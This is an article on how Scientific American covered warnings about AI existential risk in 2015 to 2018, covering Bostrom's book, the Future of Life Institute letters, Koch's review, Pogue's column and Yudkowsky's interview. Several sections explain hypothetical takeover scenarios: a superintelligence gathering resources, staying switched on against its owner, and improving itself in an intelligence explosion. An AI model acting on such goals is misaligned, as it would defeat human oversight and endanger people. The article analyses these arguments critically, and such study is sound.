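# Scientific American's coverage of AI existential risk warnings, 2015 to 2018

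## The warnings of 2014 and early 2015, and how the press received them

*Scientific American* is an American popular science magazine, in print since 1845. Between 2015 and 2018 it ran at least eight pieces on the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might end humanity: columns, invited essays, a book review, two interviews and a short web companion to one of the columns. The background to this coverage was a burst of public warnings in 2014 and January 2015 from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and a new organisation, the Future of Life Institute.

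An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing Go or recognising faces, and every system in use in 2015 was narrow. Human-level AI, which writers of the period also called strong, general or full AI, would have abilities as broad as an ordinary person's. A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI improves itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Several of the disputes below began when one person was talking about superintelligence and another answered with facts about narrow AI.

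### A book, a tweet and two remarks

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe unless its makers took great care over its goals. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes a passage in which Bostrom gives human-level machines "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, allows that they may come "considerably sooner or much later", and thinks the results could range from extremely good to human extinction.

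Brundage, then at Arizona State University, thought the book was by far the best work on its subject but had too little about what governments and companies should do. Most of the expert objections he collected were about the speed of AI progress. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence consists of many separate skills with "no one place to improve it", so no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might one day stall AI research, and added that nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

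Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was one of the book's best-known admirers. In August 2014 he tweeted about it: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." On 24 October he spoke at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where, Silicon Republic reported, someone in the audience asked for his thoughts on AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge quotes his answer at length in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. The answer is more hedged than its fame suggests. Musk said that if he had to guess at our "biggest existential threat", it was "probably that". He was "increasingly inclined" to want some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". He then said "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and joked about a man with a pentagram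 and holy water who feels sure he can control it.

The press put Musk's demon comparison in headlines, as in TIME's report, Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Musk was hardly opposed to the technology, since in March 2014 he had joined Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in putting $40 million into Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain.

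Hawking had a motor neurone disease and spoke through a synthesizer. In December, the BBC asked him about his new speech system, which used AI to learn how he thought and suggest his next word. The system was narrow AI, but he replied with a warning about human-level AI: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He had already written about the subject in April, in an article with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They called the creation of AI potentially the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last.

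Live Science's *Stephen Hawking* did include a dissenter. Charlie Ortiz, head of AI at the software company Nuance, called the fears "way overblown". He thought they assumed that more intelligent species become more controlling and more violent, and he considered the opposite more likely. This is a reasonable reply to a film like *The Terminator*, but not to Bostrom, whose argument doesn't require the machine to be malicious.

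### The open letter of January 2015

About 70 researchers attended a three-day conference on AI safety that opened in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, whose founders included Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, organised it and kept reporters away so that people could speak freely. On 11 January the institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

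The letter is four paragraphs long. In the first, the signatories describe recent successes in speech recognition, image classification, translation and self-driving vehicles. In the second, they discuss possible benefits, including the end of disease and poverty, and call for research on how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They make their main request in the third, for more research to ensure that increasingly capable systems are robust and beneficial, which they explain as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". In the fourth, a single sentence, they describe such research as important, timely and possible today. The words "risk", "danger", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in the letter.

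The twelve-page document that accompanied the letter, a later version of which was published as an article (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), does discuss superintelligence. Most of it concerns nearer problems, such as how a self-driving car should weigh a small risk of a major accident against a large risk of a minor one, who is to blame when an autonomous weapon malfunctions, and what happens to people whose jobs disappear. It divides the technical work into four areas: verification (whether engineers built a system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security, and control (whether people can still repair a system that they got wrong). Near the end, it considers whether people could lose control of a superintelligence and what research would help to find out.

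Just over 70 researchers had signed by the day of publication, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and more than 8,000 people eventually signed. The signatories included Hawking and Musk, but also Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI also signed, although he thought one-sided coverage of the dangers was giving his field a bad name. Tegmark had wanted wording that both camps could sign, which helps explain why the letter is so mild. A signature is therefore very weak evidence of how likely the signatory thought a catastrophe was.

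Many news outlets made the open letter sound more alarming than it was. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opens with a "sociopathic supercomputer", though one that is decades away. BBC News reported that experts had pledged to "rein in AI research", which no signatory had done. Live Science gave a fairly balanced report the headline *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*. Gizmodo's io9 ran *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, but explained below the headline that the signatories did not want a ban. Phys.org chose a more sober headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). Tegmark complained in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) that within a day the media had described the letter as "apocalyptic" and as "warning of a robot uprising".

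### Two complaints about the press

The angriest response came from another magazine, Popular Science. *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused reporters of reading a document online, interviewing nobody who had worked on it, and padding the story with old quotations from Musk and Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, told the magazine she was alarmed that coverage dealt almost entirely with superintelligence. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who had contributed to the letter, said that AI taking over was something a person could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us".

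Selman's doubts had some substance. He argued that extra computing power does not produce an exponential gain in ability, because the difficulty of the problems can also grow exponentially, and that people with 20 or 30 years in the field knew this better than newcomers did. He expected machines to match people at some things, such as speech and vision, within 10 or 20 years, but found it "much less clear" that they would become great programmers or mathematicians. He did worry about a system that reaches a high-level goal by a route nobody foresaw, such as a mortgage company's software that breaks privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. This is close to Bostrom's worry, on a much smaller scale.

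Popular Science then overreached by telling readers that journalists were "lying to you" and, without offering a count, that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority". Tegmark reported that most of the AI researchers at the AI safety conference in Puerto Rico put the odds of human-level machines within our lifetime above 50%. That figure does not measure how many were concerned about superintelligence, and people who attend such a conference are not a fair sample, but it does not suggest that they dismissed the subject.

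Days after the letter came out, Musk announced that he was giving $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, in grants that the institute would administer. In a video he spoke of "scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur". About $1.5 million of the money was to go to a centre that Bostrom led. Popular Science updated its article to concede that it had "underplayed" the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. The magazine seems to have been right that headlines misdescribed the letter, but it understated the organisers' concern about existential risk.

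Brundage also thought that the media were misrepresenting Bostrom and his admirers, but he was referring to the opposite sort of article, the many opinion pieces that claimed to debunk Musk and the others by listing things current AI could not do. Bostrom had argued that highly intelligent systems might be decades off or more, and that keeping them safe is hard enough to justify starting now. He had never said that current AI was dangerous. Rebutting his argument requires showing either that the safety problem is easy or that early work on it is useless, and the weakness of software in 2015 shows neither.

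### How gloomy was the coverage?

The best evidence of what ordinary AI stories were like, as opposed to a few notorious headlines, is Fast and Horvitz (2016), *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected everything *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million articles, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph's outlook on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which specific hopes and fears from a list it contained.

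Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Both kinds multiplied after 2009. Within that cheerful total, however, the share of AI articles that voiced a fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. The numbers behind this last result are small, with 231 mentions in the whole collection. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers marked it, and when they checked that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the hits were false. On the other hand, they found a similar trend in posts on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015. (Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, had signed the January letter.)

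In Britain, the most common fault seems instead to have been reliance on industry. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues examined eight months of AI stories in six mainstream outlets for the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, published in December 2018. According to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by a company's product, initiative or announcement, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Brennen's team worried that journalists were repeating companies' claims about what AI could do. Neither study isolates the stories about Bostrom, Hawking or the letter, so those stories may have been as lurid as Popular Science thought, but readers in these years would have seen far more enthusiasm than dread about AI.

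### *Scientific American* and its formats

*Imagining the thinking machine* examines how *Scientific American* covered AI from 1950 to 1975. Natale and Ballatore drew 1,240 articles on AI and neighbouring fields from the magazine's index and read about 100 of them closely, along with a similar number from the British weekly *New Scientist*. They found three habits. Writers described machines in words borrowed from biology and psychology, as when W. Grey Walter suggested in 1950 that engineers had been copying their own brains without realising it. They excused present failures by pointing to the future. In 1952, for example, one contributor expected research on games to lead to machines that would make business and military decisions. They also argued constantly about whether a thinking machine was possible at all, which Natale and Ballatore think kept the idea alive rather than weakening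 it. Researchers themselves wrote much of this for the public. That doesn't fit well with the Popular Science picture of sensible scientists trying to restrain excitable reporters, although the study covers nothing after 1975, forty years before the letter.

The format of a piece in *Scientific American* determined whose opinion a reader was getting. Staff editors and reporters produced the news, including a section called Advances. A search found no report by the magazine on the January letter from around the time the letter appeared. Regular columnists wrote under their own names and sometimes added a web companion, as David Pogue did in October 2015 with *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*.

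Outside contributors wrote the Forum. A note above *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which followed a second open letter from the institute in July 2015, defines it as "an invited essay from experts on topical issues in science and technology". The sister title *Scientific American Mind* covered psychology and neuroscience, came out every two months and ended its print edition in 2017.

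The blog network was the loosest arrangement. By Scientific American's own description, posts outside a handful of staff-run blogs went up unedited and did not necessarily represent the magazine's views. Editors invited the contributors to the Guest Blog, one of the staff-run exceptions, but its standing notice still attributed the opinions to the author alone. Old posts from the network now carry a similar disclaimer just below the magazine's name at the top of the page.

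## 2015: a weapons essay, a book review and a column on the "robot uprising"

On 7 August 2015 Scientific American published *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay by the philosopher Peter Asaro, in the Forum, its section for invited experts. Asaro backed an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had released ten days earlier. The letter called for a ban on a class of weapons and did not concern superintelligence. The institute's first open letter, in January, had called for research to make AI robust and beneficial.

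### Asaro and the July letter

The letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, presented it on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), is about weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. These would include a quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description, but not a cruise missile or a remotely piloted drone, because humans choose their targets.

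The signatories thought such weapons feasible "within years, not decades", and their main argument was about cost. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons don't need expensive materials that are hard to get. They expected that once one major power built them, the others would follow, mass production would make them cheap, and they would reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. All of this could happen with narrow AI. The signatories also acknowledged a professional motive, which was that a public backlash against AI weapons might hurt the rest of their field.

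Asaro's own case starts from the laws of war, which require anyone who fires a weapon to tell civilians from combatants and to keep the harm in proportion to the military purpose. He doubted that software could tell them apart in a confused battle, and thought even advanced AI would lack the understanding to judge proportionality. He also argued that if nobody knows in advance which target a weapon will pick, nobody is clearly responsible when it kills the wrong people. He expected arms races, and more wars, since fighting is less politically risky for leaders when fewer of their own soldiers are in danger. Hackers might turn the weapons on their owners, and opposing machines might start or escalate a conflict that no person had chosen. Apart from these risks, he thought it wrong to let a machine decide who dies.

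Better software would weaken the doubt about whether these weapons can tell civilians from combatants, and a defender of the weapons could reply that a machine never panics. But better software would not close the accountability gap, and it would probably make an arms race more tempting. Asaro's fear of machines that understand too little for the job people give them is also quite different from Bostrom's fear of machines that are too capable for people to stop.

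Asaro wrote in the week of the 70th anniversary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He compared the July letter with the one about nuclear weapons issued in 1955 by Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine others, who had observed that the people who knew most about the weapons were the gloomiest. Asaro thought the July letter significant "for the same reason", because so many of its signatories were among the people who knew AI and robotics best.

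The comparison is only partly convincing. AI researchers are good judges of whether a weapon is feasible, but they have no special knowledge of whether armies would race to build it or whether a treaty would hold. Asaro also wrote as though all the signatures, some 1,500 at the letter's release and more than 17,000 by the time of his essay, came from experts. Tegmark (2015) announced an early total of over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people in *Open letter on AI weapons*. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 20,171 signatures, of which 2,981, or about 15%, came from researchers. Asaro did not discuss enforcement either. The low cost that worried the signatories makes a ban harder to police than a nuclear treaty, because inspectors can look for enriched uranium but would struggle to find software.

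Asaro was also a campaigner. He taught at The New School in New York and had co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, according to Stanford CIS's *Killer Robots*. He has also served as a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to a news report in Stanford CIS's *Why killer robots 'must be stopped'*. None of this was improper in a section for expert opinion, and he did write of "our coalition" of 54 organisations from 25 countries, but only late in the essay, well after presenting the letter as the judgment of the people who know most. The campaign's steering committee included the Pugwash Conferences, which grew out of the Einstein and Russell letter, so even his Einstein comparison had a link to the campaign. He disclosed this in his closing paragraph.

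Pattillo (2015), in *Media Coverage on Killer Robots*, listed 1,821 articles on the July letter for the campaign, published over about six weeks in some forty languages. The true figure is somewhat lower, because his list begins with stories from 24 July, before the letter appeared, about a question-and-answer session that Hawking was to hold on Reddit. As in January, much of the attention went to the famous signatories. Some headline writers also presented the letter's warning about military uses of machines as a warning about machines acting by themselves. Live Science chose "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over", and BuzzFeed described Musk and Hawking as saving us "From The Terminators". In *Robot Weapons*, a response to the letter in *The New York Times*, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan (2015) complained that editors had illustrated much of the online coverage with stills from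 the *Terminator* films. Asaro's essay, by contrast, discusses only weapons, despite "killer robots" in its title.

Popular Science, which had been scathing about the coverage in January, was more sympathetic on this subject. In *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, the writer admitted to having been embarrassingly wrong to think a campaign for a ban was a waste of time. The magazine gave weight to LeCun's and Bengio's signatures because both had dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse as largely irrelevant. The article also raises a problem that Asaro passed over. Campaigners wanted to outlaw weapons without "meaningful human control", but the political scientist Heather Roff, who had a grant from Musk's gift to work on the question, said that everyone liked the sound of the phrase and nobody had settled what it meant. Navies already had guns that could fire on incoming missiles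 without waiting for a person. A swarm of drones built only to destroy other drones could still kill civilians if it found its targets in a crowd.

The ban that Popular Science called inevitable has not been adopted. Asaro had urged states to move to treaty negotiations under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the members were still discussing it in Geneva in November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that Russia was able to block formal negotiations all week because the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.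 Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a wide scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If the activists are right, the signatories' estimate that such weapons were "years, not decades" away was about right.

### Koch's review of *Superintelligence*

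Christof Koch addressed existential risk itself in a review of Bostrom's book for the September/October issue of *Scientific American Mind*. Koch was a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute for Brain Science (a different body from Etzioni's institute) and also wrote a column for the magazine. His review, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, is the fullest account of Bostrom among the 2015 pieces.

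Koch opened with a very short 1954 story by Fredric Brown. Engineers link the computers of 96 billion planets and ask the resulting machine whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it answers. When a man leaps for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. The story is a vivid but slightly misleading introduction to Bostrom, because it suggests a machine with a will to dominate. Koch's later question whether "a single malevolent" AI might emerge suggests the same.

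On the state of the technology Koch was careful. He separated narrow AI, which he expected to permeate society within a decade, from the human-level kind, which he thought was still far off, or at least very hard to date, because nobody can say what intelligence is. He added that most experts expected human-level AI before the end of the century if current trends continued. (He made one technical slip, describing programs that learned to play Atari games as "supervised" learners. They learned from the score, by a method called reinforcement learning, while supervised learning requires examples with the right answers attached.)

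Koch then explained the argument. No law of nature makes humans the most intelligent things possible, and competing governments and companies will keep building smarter machines. At some point the machines will help to improve their own code. Koch quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the result an "intelligence explosion" and described the first such machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. A superintelligence might have better ideas than any person, work like a team of Einsteins, or think fast enough to discover general relativity in an hour. Bostrom's worry is much the same in each case, and a superintelligence may arrive without warning.

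Whether such a machine is dangerous depends on its goals. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. The goal has no upper limit and takes no account of anything else people care about, so the machine, without any malice, converts the planet and everything on it into paper-clip factories. In a second example, a machine told to make everyone happy does so by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

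Koch disposed of the paper clips in a sentence and an "Oops", and he left out half of what makes the example work. One of Bostrom's claims is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine can be brilliant in the service of a silly aim. Koch conveyed that. Bostrom also argued that certain intermediate steps are useful for almost any aim: gathering resources, for instance, and staying switched on. A reader who hasn't met this second claim may fairly wonder why the machine doesn't stop at a warehouse full of clips, or why its owner can't unplug it. (Brown's fused switch would have been a good place to bring it in.)

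Koch also went too far in writing that the danger does not depend on how smart the machine is. A paper-clip maximiser with little intelligence would be a nuisance at worst. His examples were a narrow AI that starts a war to profit from its investments and another that launches a nuclear first strike. The second is plausible enough if somebody has given a program with a bad rule control of real missiles. But a program that can plan and provoke a war for gain is not narrow in any ordinary sense.

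The best-known attempt to give machines rules is the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Koch thought it "utterly inadequate", because in real life every option may harm someone. He asked whether a machine that obeyed it would have to prevent all wars, including those that avert a greater evil, or close polluting industries even if that caused a ten-year depression. He also asked whether the law covers fetuses and patients in a coma. Bostrom calls the wider difficulty the control problem, meaning how to engineer superintelligent machines whose actions are safe and beneficial. No list of ethical rules will solve it, partly because people disagree about what the rules should be. Koch named the US Constitution, the Chinese Communist Party and the mullahs of Iran as rival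 authorities.

Koch objected, fairly briefly, that Bostrom never explains how anyone would build such a machine. That is true, and it matters somewhat, since engineers can hardly test a safeguard for a design that doesn't exist, but it does not show that Bostrom is wrong about the consequences. Koch also found it "absurd" to assume that any superintelligence could eliminate the risk from asteroids and pandemics and would spread through the whole universe. He may be right, but a machine could be catastrophic for people long before it spread that far. Koch still concluded that Bostrom's "basic theory should be taken seriously", and warned readers that the book would unsettle them.

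Koch wrote that people must develop a science of intelligence by studying human beings and their brains, and that "only then" would they be in a better position to put effective controls in place. He had reached the same conclusion two months earlier, in a paper with the MIT neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio. *A Science of Intelligence* (Koch and Poggio, 2015) begins with almost the same sentence as the review and ends by calling for an effort on the science of human intelligence as grand as the one then going into engineering. Koch was therefore recommending his own line of research as the solution to Bostrom's problem. That doesn't make him wrong, but the review didn't mention the paper, and Bostrom's argument gives some reason for doubt. If a machine can have almost any goal, then human motives, which evolution shaped, may be a poor guide to the machine's goals.

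The subtitle of Koch (2019), *Proust among the Machines*, put computers that approach human-level intelligence "within our lifetimes". Koch has since revised the essay, and in the version now online, Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*, he writes that such a future "is here". He writes that AI has advanced far faster than neurotechnology, and that even experts did not foresee how much would come from training programs to predict the next word. His 2015 claim was about control, so this does not refute it, but if he was right, the machines have arrived before the science that was supposed to make them safe.

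### Pogue's column and its companion

David Pogue wrote about technology for Yahoo and presented science programmes on American public television. He interviewed only Tegmark for *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, his one-page column in the October issue of the main magazine. Neither Bostrom nor any critic of the idea appears in it. Pogue began with robots, which had disappointed him for most of his life until self-driving cars, nimbler drones and two-legged machines came along. That is an odd opening, since the danger Tegmark described lies in software that improves itself "over and over again, every hour or minute", and such software would not need a body.

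Tegmark gave Pogue the example of a super-intelligent car told to reach the airport as fast as possible. You would arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". The car would have done exactly what you said, but you also wanted it to obey the law and not make you sick. You left that out because any human driver would have known it. When Pogue asked whether Asimov's laws would help, Tegmark replied that almost all the stories about them are about how they go wrong.

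Pogue published more of the interview in the online companion piece, including the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then touched his food and his daughter. Like the airport car, the story illustrates the danger of a machine that takes a request literally. Tegmark also gave an example in which the victims are never consulted. He asked Pogue to imagine running a green hydroelectric project and finding an anthill in the area about to flood. Pogue would drown the ants without hating them, because his goals differed from theirs and he was stronger. Tegmark hoped AI could be designed so that people would not end up in the ants' position.

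In the companion, Tegmark also worried about who would own a superhuman machine. The first company to have one could outsmart the stock market, out-patent everyone and flood the web with persuasive articles. Speaking as the company's owner, he said he would gain enormous power "without anyone voting for me". This could happen even if the machine were perfectly obedient, so solving the control problem would not prevent it. He compared 2015 to 1925, when nuclear weapons were just an idea, and said the feared machines might exist in 20, 50 or 100 years.

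In print, Pogue moved on quickly to more immediate concerns. He called autonomous weapons "a terrorist's dream" and mentioned the July letter, with Hawking, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among its "2,500 co-signers". The full list had passed 17,000 by early August, and he seems to have used a count of the researchers alone. He then turned to unemployment. The jobs of store clerks, tax preparers and paralegals would go first, while those of kindergarten teachers and massage therapists would last longer, and Tegmark wondered where people would find a sense of purpose. These are reasonable subjects for a column, but a reader could easily mistake extinction, weapons and unemployment for degrees of a single problem. They have different causes, and a treaty on drones would not reduce the risk of extinction from an AI built to make paper clips.

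Pogue's clearest mistake is about where the warnings came from. He named Gates, Hawking and Musk, quoted Hawking's remark to the BBC, and told readers that "all three were responding to an initiative" by Tegmark, before introducing the Future of Life Institute. But Hawking was answering a question about his speech system, Musk's tweet was about Bostrom's book, and Musk's "demon" remark was a reply to an audience member. Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in a Reddit interview that he did not understand why some people were not concerned, according to *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015). Hawking and Musk had also both spoken before the institute held its first big conference or published its first letter.

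Hawking and Musk's ties to Tegmark may explain Pogue's error. Hawking had written an article with Tegmark, he and Musk both became scientific advisers to the institute, and Musk paid for its research grants. Pogue would have been right to say that they supported Tegmark's initiative. By saying they were responding to it, he made several people's worries look like the work of one organisation and left out the book that had prompted Musk's tweet.

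The column ends mildly, with Pogue saying that AI will not inevitably bring doomsday and that thought about its effects should keep pace with the technology. Tegmark added that AI might cure all diseases and eliminate poverty if people plan their course. Little of this matches a headline about a robot uprising, and Tegmark had complained in January about reporters who used that phrase for his institute's letter. The anthill example would have been the best corrective, since the ants are harmed by an engineer's indifference rather than an uprising, but Pogue left it for the web.

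*Robots Rising* (2015), the print headline of Pogue's column, was shorter and vaguer than the online one and could also have described a boom in robotics. Koch's review had the more definite headline in print, "When Computers Surpass Us", which was worded as a certainty. Online, it became a question. His 2019 essay also had a literary title in print and a question online. In these examples the online editors seem to have favored questions more than alarm, although Pogue's online question was more alarming than his print headline.

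## 2016: two researchers explain why a machine's goals could conflict with ours

In his review of Bostrom, Koch left out a step in the argument: why a machine with a harmless aim would gather resources or resist its owner. Two researchers explained this step in 2016. In March the science writer John Horgan interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, for his Scientific American blog. Yudkowsky also explained how an AI that improves itself might quickly become superintelligent. In June the printed magazine ran an essay by Stuart Russell, who had come up with the idea for the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons.

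### A sceptic interviews Yudkowsky

Horgan was a freelance writer who had previously been on the magazine's staff. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI safe. They did the interview by email, according to MIRI's *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016).

In his introduction to *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan wrote that he was "perpetually astonished by smart people who believe things I find preposterous". His examples were the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and Yudkowsky. Horgan said that Yudkowsky had never attended college and wrote with "the arrogance of the autodidact", but he also found him funny and fresh. Readers therefore saw the idea presented as one man's odd belief before they saw any argument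 for it. The further reading was mostly Horgan's own posts, including one called "Artificial brains are imminent… not!"

Several of Horgan's questions invited silly answers. He asked whether Yudkowsky might become "a superintelligent cyborg" or achieve immortality, and whether superintelligences would feel anything like sexual desire. These questions would have suited the inventor Ray Kurzweil better. Kurzweil is the best-known prophet of the Singularity, a loose term for a time when machines surpass people and change becomes too fast to follow. Horgan admitted that an earlier interview, in 2008, had gone badly because he took Yudkowsky for Kurzweil's disciple. Yudkowsky did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from people merging with machines, and he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings. He answered the cyborg question by saying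 "I don't want to be a cyborg" and by pointing out that two things together can never be likelier than one of them alone, so each vivid detail makes a forecast less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing.

When Horgan asked about sexual desire, Yudkowsky told him to picture every possible mind as a point in an enormous sphere. All the humans who ever lived fit in a tiny dot near the bottom, because their brains share one basic design. Artificial intelligence is the name for everything outside the dot, he said, so there is no single answer to what superintelligences would want. He thought engineers with enough knowledge could build one that felt sexual desire, but that this would be about as pointless as building an airplane that mates with birds. He expected many AIs with very different final goals to seek matter and energy, because both are useful for almost anything. But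 he expected the overlap to be only partial, and thought that people who understood the sphere well enough could pick out a machine that would not harm them.

Horgan liked to think that superintelligent beings would be nonviolent because they would see that violence is stupid. Yudkowsky thought this naive because he agreed with Bostrom that a machine can be highly intelligent whatever its goal. He also did not expect self-interest to restrain a paper-clip maximiser, because a machine that can take people apart for their atoms does not need their cooperation.

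The sphere is a good answer to Horgan, but it can mislead because developers do not draw a mind from it at random. They now train their systems on vast amounts of human writing, which may put the results nearer to the human dot than Yudkowsky's picture suggests. Whether that will hold for much stronger systems is still in dispute, and was one of the main disagreements in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

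### Escapism and closet goblins

Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and he asked Yudkowsky why that view was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky replied. He argued that some people will be escapists whether or not machines can improve themselves, so finding an escapist among the believers is very weak evidence. He compared it to refusing to believe in goblins in the closet because only foolish people believe in them, when the right method is to open the closet and look.

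This is correct but incomplete. Horgan could fairly have answered that most readers can't look in this closet themselves and have to rely on somebody's testimony, so the witness's motives matter. Those motives are a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but they can't replace checking it.

Yudkowsky also responded to the charge that this work is a distraction. If superintelligence never comes, or turns out to be easy to control, he argued, the money spent on MIRI would have been better spent on mosquito nets. If it does come and nobody can control it, the children the nets saved from malaria die anyway. He thought the second case more probable. That isn't quite enough to justify MIRI's budget, because the money also has to reduce the danger, and he gave Horgan no estimate of how much it would.

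### Explosion or fizzle

Yudkowsky then imagined an AI that could do the work of the people who build it, and used this ability to make an improvement of size *d* to itself. Being smarter, it would find a further improvement of size *k* times *d*, then another of *k* times that, and so on. He thought people should be arguing about whether *k* is above or below 1, because the outcome depends on it.

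If *k* is 0.5, the gains are *d*, half of *d*, a quarter of *d* and so on, and they never add up to more than 2*d*. If *k* is 0.9, the total can't pass 10*d*. If *k* is 1.1, each gain is only a tenth larger than the last, but the total passes 1,100*d* after 50 rounds, which is an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky added that *k* has to stay above 1 for long enough. If it is 1.1 for ten rounds and then drops to 0.5, the total is only about 18*d*. The formula also leaves out time. Fifty rounds would be a catastrophe for anyone hoping to keep up if each took a day, but would give people half a century to react if each took a year.

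He used chess and human evolution as evidence that *k* could exceed 1. If humans could improve AI only up to the human level, as some people hold, he argued that progress in computer chess should have slowed once programs passed the best players, and it hadn't. By the same reasoning, natural selection, which has no intelligence, could not have produced humans, and Einstein's mother would have had to be a brilliant physicist. He also disputed the view that each increase in intelligence is harder to get than the last and that humans are near the limit. A mutation with a very small benefit does not spread through a whole population, he argued, so the changes that made hominids smarter must have kept giving them an advantage. Nor did hominids need exponentially larger brains than chimpanzees. He added that signals in the brain travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, and asked why anyone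 would expect the brain's software to be closer to perfect than its hardware.

These are strong arguments against a limit at the human level, but much weaker arguments for a *k* above 1. Slow nerves suggest room for improvement, but we can't infer much from them about how hard each step would be. Evolution kept finding improvements on the way up to humans, but that doesn't settle what happens beyond them.

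Researchers have since tested the chess example using a number called *r*, which plays much the same role as *k*. If doubling the total research done on a piece of software doubles its efficiency, *r* is 1. Software that does its own research keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and loses momentum if it is below 1. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a team led by Erdil estimated *r* for computer chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that the team used the development record of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Chess programs did keep improving far past human players, as Yudkowsky said, but the best estimate is that improvements became harder to find, at a rate that would make an explosion lose momentum. The estimate does not rule out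 an explosion, because 1 is only a little over one standard error away.

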